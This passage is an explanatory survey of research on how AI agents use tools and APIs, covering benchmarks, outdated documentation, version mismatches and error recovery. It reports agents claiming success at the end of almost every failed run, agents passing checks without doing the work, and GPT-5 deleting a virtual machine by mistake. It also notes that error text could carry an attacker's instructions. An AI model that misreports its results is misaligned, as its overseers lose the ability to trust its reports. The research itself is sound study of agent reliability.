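*SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on questions about a workplace's history. People and coding agents carried out research projects over Slack, producing about 3,000 messages in 15 channels, linked to 14 GitHub repositories and nine Google Docs. An agent must use this material to answer 140 questions, including some that have no answer or rest on a false premise. The agent can only read the material, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can change data safely.

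Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 80.3%, the highest of 33 combinations of model and host. Muse Wonder, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 71% and 74%, and every other model scored below 66%. Three researchers who had not worked on the benchmark averaged 84.5% with AI tools allowed. The margin of error on their average runs from 77% to 92%, a range that includes the best agent's score.

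Many of the wrong answers followed a series of successful lookups. For example, an agent asked for the last meeting between two collaborators might find one in a channel, read the nearby messages to confirm it, and miss a later meeting in a different channel because it made too few calls.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of giving seven of the agents the Slack history: MCP tools for searching messages and listing channels, and exported files that the agents read with command-line programs such as `grep`. All seven scored higher with files, by an average of 7.9 points. The gain was 16 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 14 for GPT-5.5, but only 1 for Claude Opus 5.5, though its costs fell by 54%. The search tool wrapped each message in a lot of metadata, which filled the prompt.

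This is limited evidence for the command line over MCP, because the agents with files read data that somebody had already exported instead of sending API requests from a shell. They needed no endpoints, arguments or access tokens. The experiment compares reading a local copy with querying a service, and an agent can't post a message or cancel an order using a local copy. The small gain for Claude Opus 5.5 also suggests that the choice matters less for stronger models, although one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

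The host also affected both score and cost. Muse Wonder scored 73.7% in Meta's own Muse Code and 70.7% in Claude Code. A run of the benchmark cost $143 in Muse Code and over $500 in Claude Code.

### Whether the leaderboards still separate models

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) introduced 1,000 tasks that run on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Most tasks combine several servers and take three to six calls. The agent sees 10 to 25 tools per task, including plausible but wrong ones, so it has to choose between similar tools but doesn't have to search a catalogue of thousands.

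At publication, the best model was Claude Opus 4.5 with 62.3%. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, changed the test in April 2026. It upgraded the model that judges the answers, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored 69.8%. Scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and some of the apparent progress since early 2026 comes from the new rules.

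By October 2026 Muse Spark 1.1 led with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 (87.2%), Claude Opus 5 (85.8%), Qwen3.8 (84.5%) and GLM 5.3 (84.2%). The margins of error are about two points either way, so the other four models' ranges overlap with the leader's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was last with 40.2%. The benchmark still separates strong models from weak ones, but it can no longer rank the best. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 were not listed.

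Developers also publish their own scores, which LLM Reference collects on its *MCP-Atlas* page. The highest is 89.2%, from Meta. Some developers use only the 500 public tasks or a different judge. Moonshot, for example, reported 84.2% for Kimi K3 on the public tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, while the model scores 82.3% on Scale AI's leaderboard. Differences this small are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

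An agent can also pass a task on MCP-Atlas without giving a perfect answer. Scale AI splits the reference answer into claims, and the judge scores the agent's answer 0, ½ or 1 on each. The agent passes if the average is at least 0.75, so it can get one claim in four completely wrong and still pass. The judge reads only the final answer, so an agent that altered a record by mistake along the way would lose no points for it.

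By 2025, the leading models did well on the single-call tests in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* but still had difficulty with memory and long sequences of decisions. The single-call tests had therefore probably stopped separating the best models, but a total score doesn't show this because it averages easy tests with hard ones. It is unclear whether the harder parts still separate the models of late 2026.

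Automatic scoring introduces errors of its own. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 task runs from BFCL, MCP-Atlas and two other benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 cases, or 18.5%. Some agents had reached the goal by a route that the scoring program didn't recognise, and others passed without doing the work. On one of the benchmarks, LiveMCPBench, the same model scored between 57.9% and 76.8% over 23 repeated evaluations. The team is promoting its own benchmark, so it had a reason to look for faults. The 18.5% is also pooled across four benchmarks and may not hold for any one of them, and mistakes that affect every model equally would not change a ranking. Even so, it would be unwise to choose a model because it leads by one or two points.

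### Average success and consistency

An 80% average success rate can describe two different agents. One always completes the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest. The other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A company could identify the tasks the first agent fails and avoid giving it those, but the second might fail any task, even one it has completed repeatedly. Over five runs, the first agent succeeds every time on 80% of tasks, while the second does so on only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$.

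Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference directly. They run each of $T$ tasks several times, calculate the success rate $\hat p_t$ for each task, and define outcome consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and one that succeeds half the time contributes 0. The first agent above scores 1, and the second would score 0.36. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the average.

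Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that need web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026.

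Outcome consistency was low for all of them, and agents that could do a task often failed it on another run. Over the two years, accuracy improved much more than the overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to changes and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. That score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can attempt a task in more ways and doesn't always choose the same one.

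The agents tended to use the same kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order. The order of API calls can matter as much as which calls the agent makes, for example when it has to copy a record before deleting it. Just rewording the instructions also made many models do worse.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero where possible. Outcomes still varied, because small rounding differences on busy servers can change which token a model picks. Reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran with their defaults, so some of their variation is ordinary randomness. The tests used one host per benchmark and predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, which may be more consistent. But consistency improved little over two years of rising accuracy, so higher average accuracy alone is no reason to expect more consistency.

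### What simulated APIs leave out

Researchers often test agents on copies of a service, because a copy is easy to reset and mistakes don't affect real users. SlackBench's tools, for example, imitate Slack's. To check them, Li and colleagues also ran four agents on some of the questions with Slack's official MCP tools. The agents did as well or better with the official tools in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 47% to 58% on search questions, while GPT-5.4 mini did not improve. A simulation can thus make an agent look worse than it is, perhaps because developers train their models on the official tools.

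More often, a simulation leaves out complications that real APIs have. *Beyond Perfect APIs* compared seven earlier benchmarks and found that none included advertisements in the results, advisory notices or errors caused by the limits of a user's plan. Because the Azure tasks ran on real subscriptions, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues discovered that agents gave up when a region's quota ran out. A simulated cloud with unlimited capacity would not have exposed this.

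Real servers don't remove the problem entirely. MCP-Atlas runs real server software with real delays and error messages, but it loads fixed data so the answers stay the same. No colleague edits a record after the agent reads it and before the agent changes it. Scale AI also added retries for temporary errors, which make the comparison between models fairer but remove a difficulty the agent would face on a live service.

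The tests also leave out the consequences of mistakes. During the Azure tests, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, which Azure can't reverse. The researchers had a script that rebuilt everything for each task, so they could run it again. On a company's own account, the same call could have destroyed a machine that people were using.

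## Incomplete and outdated documentation

Most of the benchmarks described so far gave the agent accurate documentation. Real documentation often leaves things out or describes a different version of the service. An agent can sometimes fill a gap by guessing from names, and many gaps cause an error before the call has any effect. A call written for another version can do more harm, because the service may accept it and do something the agent did not intend.

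### Missing descriptions

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, measured how omissions from documentation affected performance on 212 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark built on public web APIs. Much of the published documentation already had gaps, so they first had an OpenAI model fill them. Nine models then attempted the tasks with four versions of the documentation: complete, without function descriptions, without parameter descriptions, and without either. All four versions kept the function and parameter names. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

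| Model | Complete | No function descriptions | No parameter descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 57.8% | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Average of all nine | 60.0% | 58.0% | 56.1% | 55.1% |

Removing everything except the names lowered scores by about 5 points on average, though GPT-4o lost only 2.5, or about five tasks. Parameter descriptions mattered more than function descriptions for eight of the nine models. This is plausible, since a model can often infer a function's purpose from its name but can't tell which format a parameter called `date` expects. Differences of a point or two are probably noise. For example, Qwen2.5 72B did better with no descriptions than with function descriptions alone. All nine models date from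 2024 or earlier.

Names help less when the documentation doesn't explain what a number means. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a small calendar, task list and mail client built for the experiment. In one part, the documentation gave a value's range, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Real services differ on this. In Todoist's API reference and two MCP servers for Todoist, the top priority is 1 in some places and 4 in others.

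Six models from 2026 completed 63% of tasks in which the documentation left out a detail. The models followed their own default for the missing detail and succeeded when the service used the same one. When the missing detail was how the service numbered months, they succeeded in every run where January was 1 and in 40% of runs where it was 0. The service accepted wrong month numbers as well as correct ones.

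### Specifications that leave out how to connect

A program that turns an OpenAPI specification into tools can use only what the specification contains. Mastouri and colleagues tested 2,190 generated tools for 77 APIs, and 1,666 of them (76%) worked at first. The researchers told the model which tool to use and gave it valid inputs, so the failures came from the specifications rather than the model's choices.

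In about four fifths of the failures, the specification omitted or misdescribed how the API authenticates callers. Other specifications had an unusable server address, such as the placeholder `{{service-root}}` in ADP's, or left out a required header, such as Notion's version header. Two marked some operations as public although the server required a token. Wrong parameter types caused only four failures, all at GitLab.

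One such mistake usually disables most of an API. All 151 Stripe tools and all 81 GitHub tools in the sample failed, accounting for 44% of the failures. Of the remaining tools, 85% worked, so the overall success rate of 76% depends heavily on which services were sampled.

Mastouri and colleagues then wrote a program that compared each specification with the vendor's prose documentation and asked GPT-4.1 to correct the mismatches. This raised the share of working tools to 94.2% but broke ten that had worked before. For two APIs, neither the specification nor the documentation contained a usable server address, and GPT-4.1 filled in the placeholder `https://api.example.com`.

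Missing credentials and made-up addresses stop an agent from using a service, but they rarely damage data. A server rejects a request that lacks valid credentials, and a request to a made-up address never reaches the service.

### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) examined the published versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%. The modifications include reworded tool descriptions, which were one of the most common changes, so these figures don't mean that half of the old calls would fail.

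They then had a language model alter 123 working servers in similar ways and tested 12 models on 201 tasks before and after the changes. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents received the current tool descriptions both times, so outdated knowledge can't explain the drop. Part of the drop may come from the method, since a language model wrote the tasks for the original servers and the researchers validated them with trial runs on those servers. Adding and modifying tools lowered performance, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference, so having more tools to choose from may be part of the problem.

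### The same call, public or private

Outdated documentation is more dangerous when an old call remains valid but its meaning changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found this in GitHub's own MCP server. Suppose an agent has to create a private repository for payroll scripts. In version 1.4.0 of the server, repositories are private by default, so the agent can correctly send just a name:

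```json
{"name": "create_repository",
 "arguments": {"name": "payroll-scripts"}}
```

If a call omits the `private` argument, version 1.4.0 of the server sends GitHub a request for a private repository, while version 1.3.0 requests a public one. The argument is optional in both versions, so the call passes a schema check in either. An ordinary MCP call doesn't record which version's documentation the agent used. Kim and Kang confirmed both results using the released server code and a program that recorded outgoing requests, so they didn't have to create any repositories.

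The mismatch is harmful only when an agent expects version 1.4.0 but reaches 1.3.0. It then gets a public repository instead of a private one, and anyone can read the scripts it uploads next. In the reverse case, the repository is private instead of public, which is inconvenient but exposes nothing.

Routine maintenance can cause the harmful mismatch. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, as a company might during a gradual upgrade. Every call written for 1.4.0 that reached 1.3.0 requested a public repository. In another test, they held calls back until the operators' software had replaced every copy of 1.4.0 with 1.3.0, and all of those calls then requested public repositories. Such a change can also happen while a call waits for a person's approval, and the arguments the person approves look the same before and after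 the change.

Microsoft's Azure MCP Server has a similar problem. Release 2.0.0-beta.32 added an option for public network access that is off by default. The previous release, beta.31, turns access on when it receives the same call without that option. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls.

For GitHub, the simplest remedy is to write `"private": true` even where it is the default. This kept the repository private in both versions. Setting the value explicitly may not work for Azure, because the Azure option is new in beta.32 and beta.31 might reject or ignore it.

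A server's behaviour can change while its tool definitions stay the same, so rereading the definitions doesn't always reveal a change. For example, version 0.22.2 of DBHub, which connects agents to databases, let a call change data in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 refuses the same call.

Kim and Kang propose a more general remedy in which the host records the server version behind each call when the model writes it. The host may also name a replacement version then, but only if an analysis of the replacement's source code shows that its effect is acceptable for the call's arguments. In a test with six waiting calls, this method let through the three that would stay private and stopped the three that would become public. Requiring the exact version stopped all six. The test was small, and the method requires a reviewed analysis of each server's code, so most developers will find it easier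 to state important arguments explicitly.

### Experience with an earlier version

An agent can also make an outdated call even when it has the correct documentation, because it remembers how the service used to work. In the main experiment by Xu and colleagues, most agents completed one task and then received a similar one. Between the tasks, the service stayed the same for some of these agents and changed without notice for others, for example by renaming the field for an event's participants from `attendees` to `guests`. A comparison group started with the second task. The service accepted outdated calls, ignored any field it didn't recognise, and returned the same response as for a correct call.

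The table shows how often the agents completed the second task.

| Where the agent could find the current rule | No experience | Current experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Only in the documentation (names of fields and values) | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Only in the documentation (meaning of a number) | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Nowhere (meaning of a number) | 63% | 100% | 23% |

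Agents with experience of a service did better than agents without it when the service stayed the same, especially if the documentation was incomplete. After the service changed, they did worse. About half of the agents with outdated experience failed even when the tool definition listed the new field, because they copied their earlier call. In one run, the model identified a field as missing from the definition and used it anyway. Agents with experience searched the documentation before their first write in at most 6% of runs. In almost every failed run, the agent reported success at the end.

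When the tool definitions listed the fields and value types, Qwen3.8-Flash completed every task despite outdated experience, because it read the stored result after each write and corrected its mistakes. MiniMax-M3 never checked the stored results and completed 5% of tasks. Average success fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. Success fell less for agents that kept notes or reusable scripts instead of the full conversation, but they still often wrote the old field names into their notes.

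A notice that the service had changed raised the agents' success rate only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to check the documentation raised the rate to 99% when it was in the task message. The same instruction lowered the rate to 29% when it was in the system prompt, which contains the host's standing instructions, because the agents followed it on the first task and ignored it on the second. The instruction made little difference when the documentation didn't contain the answer.

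Telling the agent to read back the result and correct any mismatch was more reliable. It raised the success rate to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. But with incomplete documentation, the agents made 10.6 model calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with current experience.

These rates don't measure how often an ordinary update causes a failure, because Xu and colleagues chose changes that would produce no error. A server that rejects unknown fields would have exposed some of the mistakes. None of the six models was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

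### Repairs that pass their tests

An agent may be asked to repair a program once someone notices that an update has broken it. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 73 repair tasks, nearly all involving documented changes in Python, Node.js or the database program SQLite. These aren't web APIs, but some of the changes are as easy to miss as a new default. For example, after one update a program prints a priority as `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`.

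The researchers listed possible repairs for each task, ran them all and compared the results with hidden tests. A check that used only typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note, chosen to trigger the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%.

These percentages cover every wrong repair on the researchers' lists, including many that a model would rarely choose. When GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, chose the repairs, the check accepted a wrong repair in 22 of 456 attempts with typical inputs and in 7 with the extra input. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the counts were 98 and 24.

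Models also wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without errors, the extra input reduced the share that passed from 65% to 11% for qwen3.6, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes. The method also needs a release note that mentions the change.

### Learning an API by calling it

If the documentation is unreliable, an agent could instead learn what an API does by trying it. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tests this ability with PAU, a benchmark whose test set has 741 Python functions. The model being tested gets two example inputs with their outputs, but no code and no meaningful names. It chooses an input, sees the output, revises its description of the function and decides whether to continue. One model then grades the description, and another tries to rebuild the function from it.

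The best model, listed as Claude-4-Opus, scored 2 or lower out of 5 on more than 45% of the functions. The paper concludes that no model understood more than 45%, which is a different claim. It also reports moderate success for the strongest models on nearly half of the functions, so the safest conclusion is that they understood roughly half.

Most models did about as well with only the two examples as when they could also call the function. Among the failures of the three strongest models, 49% came from too little exploration, as they rarely tried inputs that might disprove their guess. Another 43% came from settling on a description that contradicted results they had already seen. For example, one function returns true only if a lowercase letter comes before an uppercase one. Claude-4-Opus saw it return false for `ABC` and still concluded that any uppercase letter was enough.

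Descriptive names like `create_repository` make real APIs easier to figure out than the functions in PAU, but experimenting with them is riskier because calls can change data. PAU's functions store nothing, so a bad experiment has no consequences.

Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025), in *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, gave agents example calls instead of documentation and tested them in simulated workplaces where calls have effects. Some agents could also practise. The agents had the most trouble choosing parameter values. In one practice run, an agent had to answer a colleague's latest email. It assumed that the email's ID was 12345678 and called `reply_email` without searching first. No such email existed, so the call failed, and the agent searched for the right one. If the ID had belonged to another message, the agent could have sent the reply to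 the wrong person.

### Which exploratory calls are safe

On a live service, an agent can safely start by reading the documentation and listing the available tools. Calls that only read data, such as a GET request for a single record, are usually safe, but they can still use up a quota or bring private information into the conversation. The HTTP method is also only a rough guide to what an endpoint does. A read-only token that the service enforces is better protection than a read-only setting in the tool, which can fail, as DBHub's did.

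A write request can change data even when the agent expects an error. An agent could test whether a calendar still accepts `attendees` by sending a request with that field, but a service that ignores unknown fields would create the event anyway. Unusual inputs are riskier still. The models in PAU needed to try more of them, but on a live service, a deletion with an empty filter might apply to every record. Agents often shouldn't run the most informative tests of a destructive endpoint on real data.

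Experimental writes therefore belong in a test account, or on records that the agent created for testing and nobody else uses. An agent that is unsure whether GitHub makes new repositories public by default could create an empty one with a meaningless name and check. This exposes no files, though someone may have to remove the repository. The same approach doesn't work for actions that affect people outside the account. Creating a test event with real guests may send invitations, and deleting the event doesn't recall them.

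Even a safe test shows only how the version that handled it behaves. During a gradual upgrade, the agent's test could reach version 1.4.0 and create a private repository, and its next call could reach 1.3.0 and create a public one.

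## Repairing a call after an explicit error

When a service rejects a call, the agent has to decide whether to send the same call again, send a different one, or stop. The right choice depends on the kind of error.

### Four kinds of error

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors into four kinds by what the agent should do next. The table applies these kinds to the tic-tac-toe service.

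| Kind | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | `503 Service Unavailable` | Send the same call again, if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | `422`, with the message "row must be at most 3" | Correct the row and call again |
| Unrecoverable | `403 Forbidden`, because the token does not permit changes to the board | Stop and tell the user |
| Unclear | `404 Not Found` | Look for the cause, or report the problem |

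Repeating a GET request is usually harmless, but repeating a payment request might make the payment twice. A 404 may mean that the agent wrote the address wrongly, that someone deleted the record, or that the service is hiding a private record from a token without access to it.

Whether an error is recoverable also depends on what the agent can do. A 401 response means the service did not accept the caller's credentials. Woo and colleagues' software treats this as unrecoverable, but an agent can fix it if its session has expired and it has a tool for logging in again.

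### How often agents recover

Agents usually notice explicit errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL and injected a fault into one tool call in most trials. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the test environments produce errors of their own.

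In Kraishan's tests, a timeout or a renamed parameter made little difference to the outcome, but a missing tool did more harm. Only 39.9% of runs with a missing tool ended in the same state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3% of the time.

Recovery also varies with the type of error. In *LH-Bench* (2026), coding agents running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned visual designs into working code and recovered from 70% of 590 errors. They recovered from more than 85% of syntax, type and build errors, which come with precise messages, but from only 17% of configuration errors, which give ambiguous signals. The precise messages probably helped, but configuration errors may also be harder to fix.

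*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,259 recorded runs of agents that use websites and desktop programs. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without help. Many were errors such as typing into the wrong field, which may produce no error message, so the rate is only a rough guide to how often agents repair API calls.

The agents failed to repair 45% of their errors on desktop tasks and 67% on web tasks. The web tasks used a different model and host, so the gap may not be due to the websites. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to repair 54% of its errors, compared with 39% for Kimi K2.5 and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Successful repairs typically took two or three steps, though one took 78.

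Duan and colleagues compared types of error only within a run. After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of other types. They may have reused the earlier repair, or some types of error may simply be easier to repair. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, but only 18% when they repaired some and 21% when they repaired none.

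### ToolMaze: temporary and permanent errors

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests whether agents respond differently to temporary and permanent failures. It has 270 simulated tools, modelled on real APIs, and 400 tasks at four levels of difficulty. First-level tasks have a single sequence of steps. In second-level tasks, the agent can replace a failed tool with an equivalent one or with several smaller steps. The third level requires replacing one series of tools with another, and the fourth combines several such choices.

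Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults. Two return wrong data without an error message, and the other two are explicit errors. A temporary error, such as a 503, affects only the first call, so the agent should try again. A permanent error, such as a 410 for a tool that no longer exists, affects every call to that tool, so the agent should switch to an alternative or, at the first level, stop and report the problem. The simulator always returns the same error for a given task and fault, which makes the comparison between models fair.

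The table shows how often four of the nine models succeeded. The "warned" columns give results for a prompt that states that tools may fail and explains how to respond.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Temporary, warned | Permanent error | Permanent, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 76% | 27% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 60% | 66% | 33% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 65% | 30% | 43% |
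| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 68% | 71% | 35% | 47% |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well with temporary errors as without any fault, so it could retry but often didn't without the warning. Permanent errors remained difficult for all four models.

The agents did worst at the first level, where a permanent error leaves no alternative and they should stop. With the standard prompt, which required them to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping, the nine models succeeded in only 1% to 9% of these tasks. Adding an instruction to stop and report the failure if no tool could do the job raised success from 9% to 60% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 6% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scoring is also strict, because according to Woo and colleagues, an agent passes such a task only if it calls no other tool after reaching the failed one. An agent that went on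 to carry out an unrelated part of the request would therefore fail.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

Most hosts return an error to the model as the result of the failed call and add nothing else. Woo and colleagues tested whether a different presentation would help, using 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models simulated tools that only read data, made a call fail, and recorded the next action. They compared four main forms:

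- The host leaves the error as it is.
- The host adds a sentence of guidance to the error, for example that the failure is temporary and the same call should work if repeated.
- The host deletes the failed call and its error. It then adds a note to the user's earlier message, containing the call, the error and the same guidance.
- The host keeps the failed call and its error, and puts the same note in a new user message after them.

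The table shows how often four of the models took the right action with the first three forms.

| Model | Temporary: unchanged | Temporary: guidance | Temporary: deleted, with note | Unrecoverable: unchanged | Unrecoverable: deleted, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
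| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The guidance contains the right answer, so these figures measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose an error. After temporary errors, Qwen3-8B still almost always ignored advice included in the error, but always followed it when it was in the user's message. After fixable errors, it always followed the advice in either place.

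Deleting the failed exchange made Llama 3.3 70B much less likely to stop after an unrecoverable error. The model correctly stopped after 95% of these errors when it received the error unchanged, but after only 2% when the host deleted the exchange and added the note. In the remaining cases, it kept calling tools. When the host kept the exchange and put the note in a new message, the model stopped every time. Llama 3.1 8B rarely stopped even with the unchanged error. Adding "Do not call any tool again." made no difference, but a new user message after the failed exchange made it stop in 59 of 60 cases.

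Keeping the exchange and adding a new message is therefore the safer choice, but nearly all of its average advantage over deletion came from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The new message also repeats the tool's error text in the user's role, so an attacker who controls an error message could use it to give the model instructions.

Woo and colleagues built this form into software that runs open models and tested it on the first level of ToolMaze. The software raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. Most of the smaller models' gain came from temporary errors, where success rose from 3% to 28%. The software made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks.

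A host that had to work out the kind of each error from its text gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong guidance for 4%, and none for the rest. A host that knew the kind of every error did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put the guidance in the error message, where it usually helps less. Identifying the kind of error correctly may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears.

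None of the 13 models is a frontier model. The frontier models in ToolMaze also improved when the prompt included instructions for handling failures, but Zhu and colleagues didn't vary where the error appeared. The best evidence on newer models is about how errors are worded.

### Instructions in error messages

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models in September 2026. The agents could call tools but had no terminal, browser or clock. Xu and Wu replayed BFCL tasks up to a chosen call, made that call fail, and continued from the same point with different error messages.

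In one test, the agent's login had expired, but it still had a login tool and the credentials it had used earlier, so it could fix the problem in two calls. The error message contained only the cause, the cause and an instruction to run a terminal command, or the cause and the name of the login tool. In another test, the service rejected a call because of a rate limit. The message contained either GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying.", or an instruction to wait a few seconds and repeat a named call. The table shows how often the agents recovered.

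| Model | Login: cause only | Login: terminal command | Login: tool named | Rate limit: "Wait before retrying." | Rate limit: call named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% | 4% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% | 7% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% | 1% | 79% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in the test, did worst with the terminal command. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user, even though the login tool was available. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models follow written instructions more closely, which fits OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra. An unsuitable instruction in an error message may therefore do more harm as models improve.

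The rate-limit results are harder to interpret. In the experiment a repeated call succeeded immediately, while a real service might have rejected it again. Xu and Wu also counted it as a failure when an agent stopped and told the user, although this is a reasonable response for an agent that has no clock and therefore no reliable way to wait.

Xu and Wu also collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular MCP servers. On credential errors, 62 of 67 suggested steps required a terminal, a configuration change or a web page. The server had a tool that could make the repair in only 12 of those 62 cases. In the other 50, a better-worded message could not have helped the agent make the repair with the server's tools.

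A host can remove such instructions before the agent reads them. When GPT-6 Luna removed them for the expired logins, average recovery after the terminal-command message rose from 45% to 82%. The same filter would be a mistake for rate limits, because agents that received only the cause recovered in 5% of trials.

The wording of the error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the call itself, such as a missing field or a number in the wrong format. The models repaired 79% to 99% of these calls, depending on the type of mistake and the message, and did about as well when the message was only "Operation failed."

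### A trial of schemas and field-level messages

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether stricter tool descriptions and more detailed errors would help one very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. They gave the same information about each tool as free text or as a strict schema. In a third condition, they combined the schema with error messages that identified the faulty field and the expected value. The trial covered eight software-diagnosis tasks, with limits of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps, and produced 276 scored runs.

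The agent failed every task in every condition. Compared with free text, schemas reduced the average number of invalid calls per run from 5.39 to 3.72, but valid calls that didn't help rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The combined total rose from 6.3 to 6.8, so schemas mostly replaced invalid calls with unhelpful ones.

Field-level messages did not improve either average. The trial shows that a model can make fewer invalid calls without completing more work. Because no run succeeded, we can't tell from it whether field-level messages help a model that can finish the task.

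### Why repeated attempts can loop

After a failure, the conversation contains the failed call as well as the error. Language models tend to copy text that is already in front of them, so the record of a failure can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measures this effect. Let $P(a \mid C)$ be the probability that a model writes call $a$ after conversation $C$, and let $e$ be the error that the call returns. The corrective gain is

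$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C, a, e)$$

If $G$ is positive, the record of the failure makes the model less likely to write the same call again. Gumaan found that $G$ was negative on average for all six models tested (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). The average was about −1.03 per token, so the odds of each token in the failed call rose 2.8-fold. When only four possible calls were compared, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

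Gumaan also replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The comparison showed that 83% of the effect came from the call's text being present. An instruction not to repeat the call did little because it left that text in place. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failed attempt and starting again was the worst option, and made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. The model received the same conversation that had produced the mistake, so it tended to make the same mistake again. Woo and colleagues also deleted the exchange, but avoided this problem by leaving the model a note of what had failed.

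This copying effect seems to mostly affect very small models. In Woo and colleagues' larger models, the corrective gain averaged about +0.5 per token, and the record made a repeat more likely in only about 12% of cases.

Larger models can still get stuck trying variations of a call that cannot work. In up to 22.2% of trials in Kraishan's tests, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault, but rarely with identical arguments. Some of these calls may have been legitimate, such as when the task was to create three files. A host that checks only for identical calls would miss most of these runs, but stopping the agent at its third consecutive call to the same tool would interrupt useful work.

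### When the server refuses permission

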